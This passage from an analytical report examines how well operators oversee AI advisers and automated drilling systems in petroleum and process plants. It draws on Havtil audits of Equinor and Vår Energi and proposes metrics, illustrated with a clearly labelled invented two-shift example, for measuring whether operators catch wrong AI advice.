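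These findings show that such failings occur, but not how common they are. The paper gives no counts, and the regulator chooses audits by risk, so the projects it inspects are not a random sample. Lootz and colleagues also met developers who understood major accidents well and wanted to test their systems properly. Even so, I think the paper is stronger evidence about oversight than the suppliers' announcements, because inspectors asked how people would cope if the system failed.

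The regulator Havtil's dealings with Equinor, the Norwegian oil company, show how hard it can be to get that question answered before a system is widely used. In 2021 Havtil audited automated drilling on a rig that Transocean ran for Equinor. It found six breaches of the rules, including problems with competence, procedures and alarms, and noted that the companies had not properly updated their analyses after software changes. In a 2022 audit of other Equinor work that used Novos, an automated drilling control system, Havtil found that Equinor had not drawn up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos that ensured it met safety requirements. Havtil ordered the company to do so.

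Equinor later confirmed that Novos was in use on several facilities, although it still rated the system as "ready for first use" and had not taken the qualification any further. Havtil's *Order to Equinor* calls the use on additional facilities a serious breach. The new order required Equinor to demonstrate that Novos could satisfy the rules before using it on any more facilities, and Havtil gave the company until 1 June 2026 to comply.

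Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) describes a case at a second oil company, Vår Energi, where a December 2025 audit led to an order the following February. This case and Equinor's both concern software that controls drilling, so they are not evidence of how operators treat advice. But a supplier could just as easily install advisory software at several sites before anyone had tested how well people could oversee it. Havtil told the industry in *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) that its existing safety rules apply equally to AI.

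### Oversight kept, weakened and not measured

The best-supported finding is that operators usually keep the final say. In Havtil's *AI and risk in Norway’s petroleum industry*, Linn Iren Vestly Bergh says that companies use AI as decision support and people "still have a hand on the wheel". Bergh adds that people's attention may wander as the work becomes routine, or the AI's version of the truth may cloud their judgement.

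Port Arthur's forecasts also came before an ordinary alarm, which would presumably still sound if the model missed a dip. This gave the refinery a kind of independent safeguard, which it would lose if it later removed the alarm because the forecasts seemed reliable, or if operators waited for a forecast before taking the alarm seriously.

There is much less direct evidence that oversight has weakened. No public field study appears to have measured whether operators with an AI adviser read fewer instruments or make fewer independent checks than before. Laboratory results and accidents with older software give reason to expect that they do, but we don't know how often this happens with AI in working plants.

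Lootz and colleagues quote a proposal in Norway from the chief executive of a major oil company, who wants AI to monitor safety barriers, the equipment and systems that prevent accidents or limit their effects. The executive argues that programmers write fixed logic for each barrier, while an AI agent could handle thousands of such logics automatically. That could reveal a failing barrier sooner. The clear risk is that operators would stop checking barriers themselves, and then a single error by the agent could leave a failed barrier unnoticed. Havtil's *AI on the fast track* calls for a way to detect unsafe conditions that is independent of the system containing AI, which would guard against this.

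Most of the evidence we would want is missing. No plant appears to have published how often its operators accept or override AI advice, or how often they are right to do so. There also seem to be no public figures on whether plants employed fewer operators or gave each one more equipment to supervise after installing AI advisers. Klein and Robert described operators' reactions, but both are engineers who worked on the pilot, and independent interviews with operators would be more convincing.

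Lootz and colleagues (2025) knew of no investigation of an AI incident in the petroleum industry, in Norway or elsewhere, and Bergh (2025) repeated later that year that there had been none. No investigator appears to have publicly blamed an accident at a refinery, chemical plant or power station on an operator's acceptance of AI advice.

The lack of reported AI incidents is only weak evidence that AI advice is safe. Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* explains that there are no set criteria for reporting AI incidents and that the regulator has received no reports of any. A company could record an operator's acceptance of wrong advice as human error and never mention that the advice came from an AI. The relevant details may also exist but stay private. Havtil's *Can artificial intelligence help improve learning from incidents*, which followed a workshop in October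 2025, noted that the best information about root causes is in companies' own investigation and incident reports. A simple first step would be to add a question to every incident form about what the AI recommended and what the operator did.

### What a plant could log

A company can check whether its oversight works without waiting for an accident. It could log the share of wrong advice that operators catch, how long they take to notice it, the share of their overrides that prove right, and how well they perform with the system off.

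The following example is invented. Two shifts at a formaldehyde plant each receive 200 recommendations from the same adviser over six months, and six of each 200 are wrong. Engineers later review every case. Each shift also handles 20 simulated faults without the adviser.

| Measure | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Wrong advice caught | 5 of 6 (83%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
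| Typical time to notice wrong advice | 50 seconds | 170 seconds |
| Overrides that proved right | 5 of 10 (50%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Faults handled correctly with the adviser off | 17 of 20 (85%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |

The acceptance rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is the same for both shifts and so does not show that shift B misses most of the errors. The share of overrides that proved right does differ, but it needs careful interpretation. Half of shift A's overrides were mistakes, but they would still be worthwhile overall if each mistake lost a few minutes of production and each correct override prevented a fire.

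Time to notice an error is measured only for errors that somebody noticed, so the company should always report it with the share of errors caught. It also has to compare that time with how long operators have to act. If operators had two minutes to act on the methanol tank, shift B's only catch would have come too late.

Performance with the adviser off needs to be compared with performance before the adviser was introduced. If shift B had handled 17 of the 20 faults before, its 12 with the adviser off would suggest that skills had faded. If it had handled only 12 before, the adviser would not explain the low score, though the shift would still need more training.

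Finding out which recommendations were wrong is the difficult part. Engineers will naturally review overrides, because somebody objected, but the dangerous errors are among the recommendations operators accepted. In the example, the two shifts accepted 380 recommendations, six of them wrong. If engineers reviewed a random tenth of the 380, they would have about a 53% chance of finding none of the six, and the company could easily conclude that its operators had caught every error.

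Even a complete review can include too few errors to compare shifts reliably. Shift A caught five errors and shift B caught one, but if both were equally good at catching errors, chance would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time. A better adviser makes fewer errors, so the plant has to wait longer for enough of them to judge its operators.

A simulator can supply the errors without endangering the plant. If shift A caught 25 of 30 planted errors, its true detection rate would plausibly lie between about 65% and 94%. That range is much narrower than the 36% to over 99% from five out of six. The company would have to spread the errors over many sessions and mix them with good advice so that operators don't come to expect them.

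Ordinary logs can help between these tests. Amazu and colleagues found that some records of operators' behaviour help predict whether they will respond correctly to an alarm. But some companies would first have to improve their record-keeping. Havtil's *Report on alarm management systems in driller's cabins* describes companies with high alarm rates, many alarms that stayed on, and inadequate tools for analysing them. A company that cannot analyse its alarms will struggle to reconstruct what an operator could have known when the adviser was wrong.

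Operators also need to know what the company will do with the results. If managers count every mistaken override against an operator, the operator's safest choice is to accept the advice, and the override figures will look better even though oversight has become worse. Johnsen and Park point to European aviation rules that protect front-line staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, except in cases of gross negligence or deliberate violations. A plant could adopt the same rule before it starts logging overrides.
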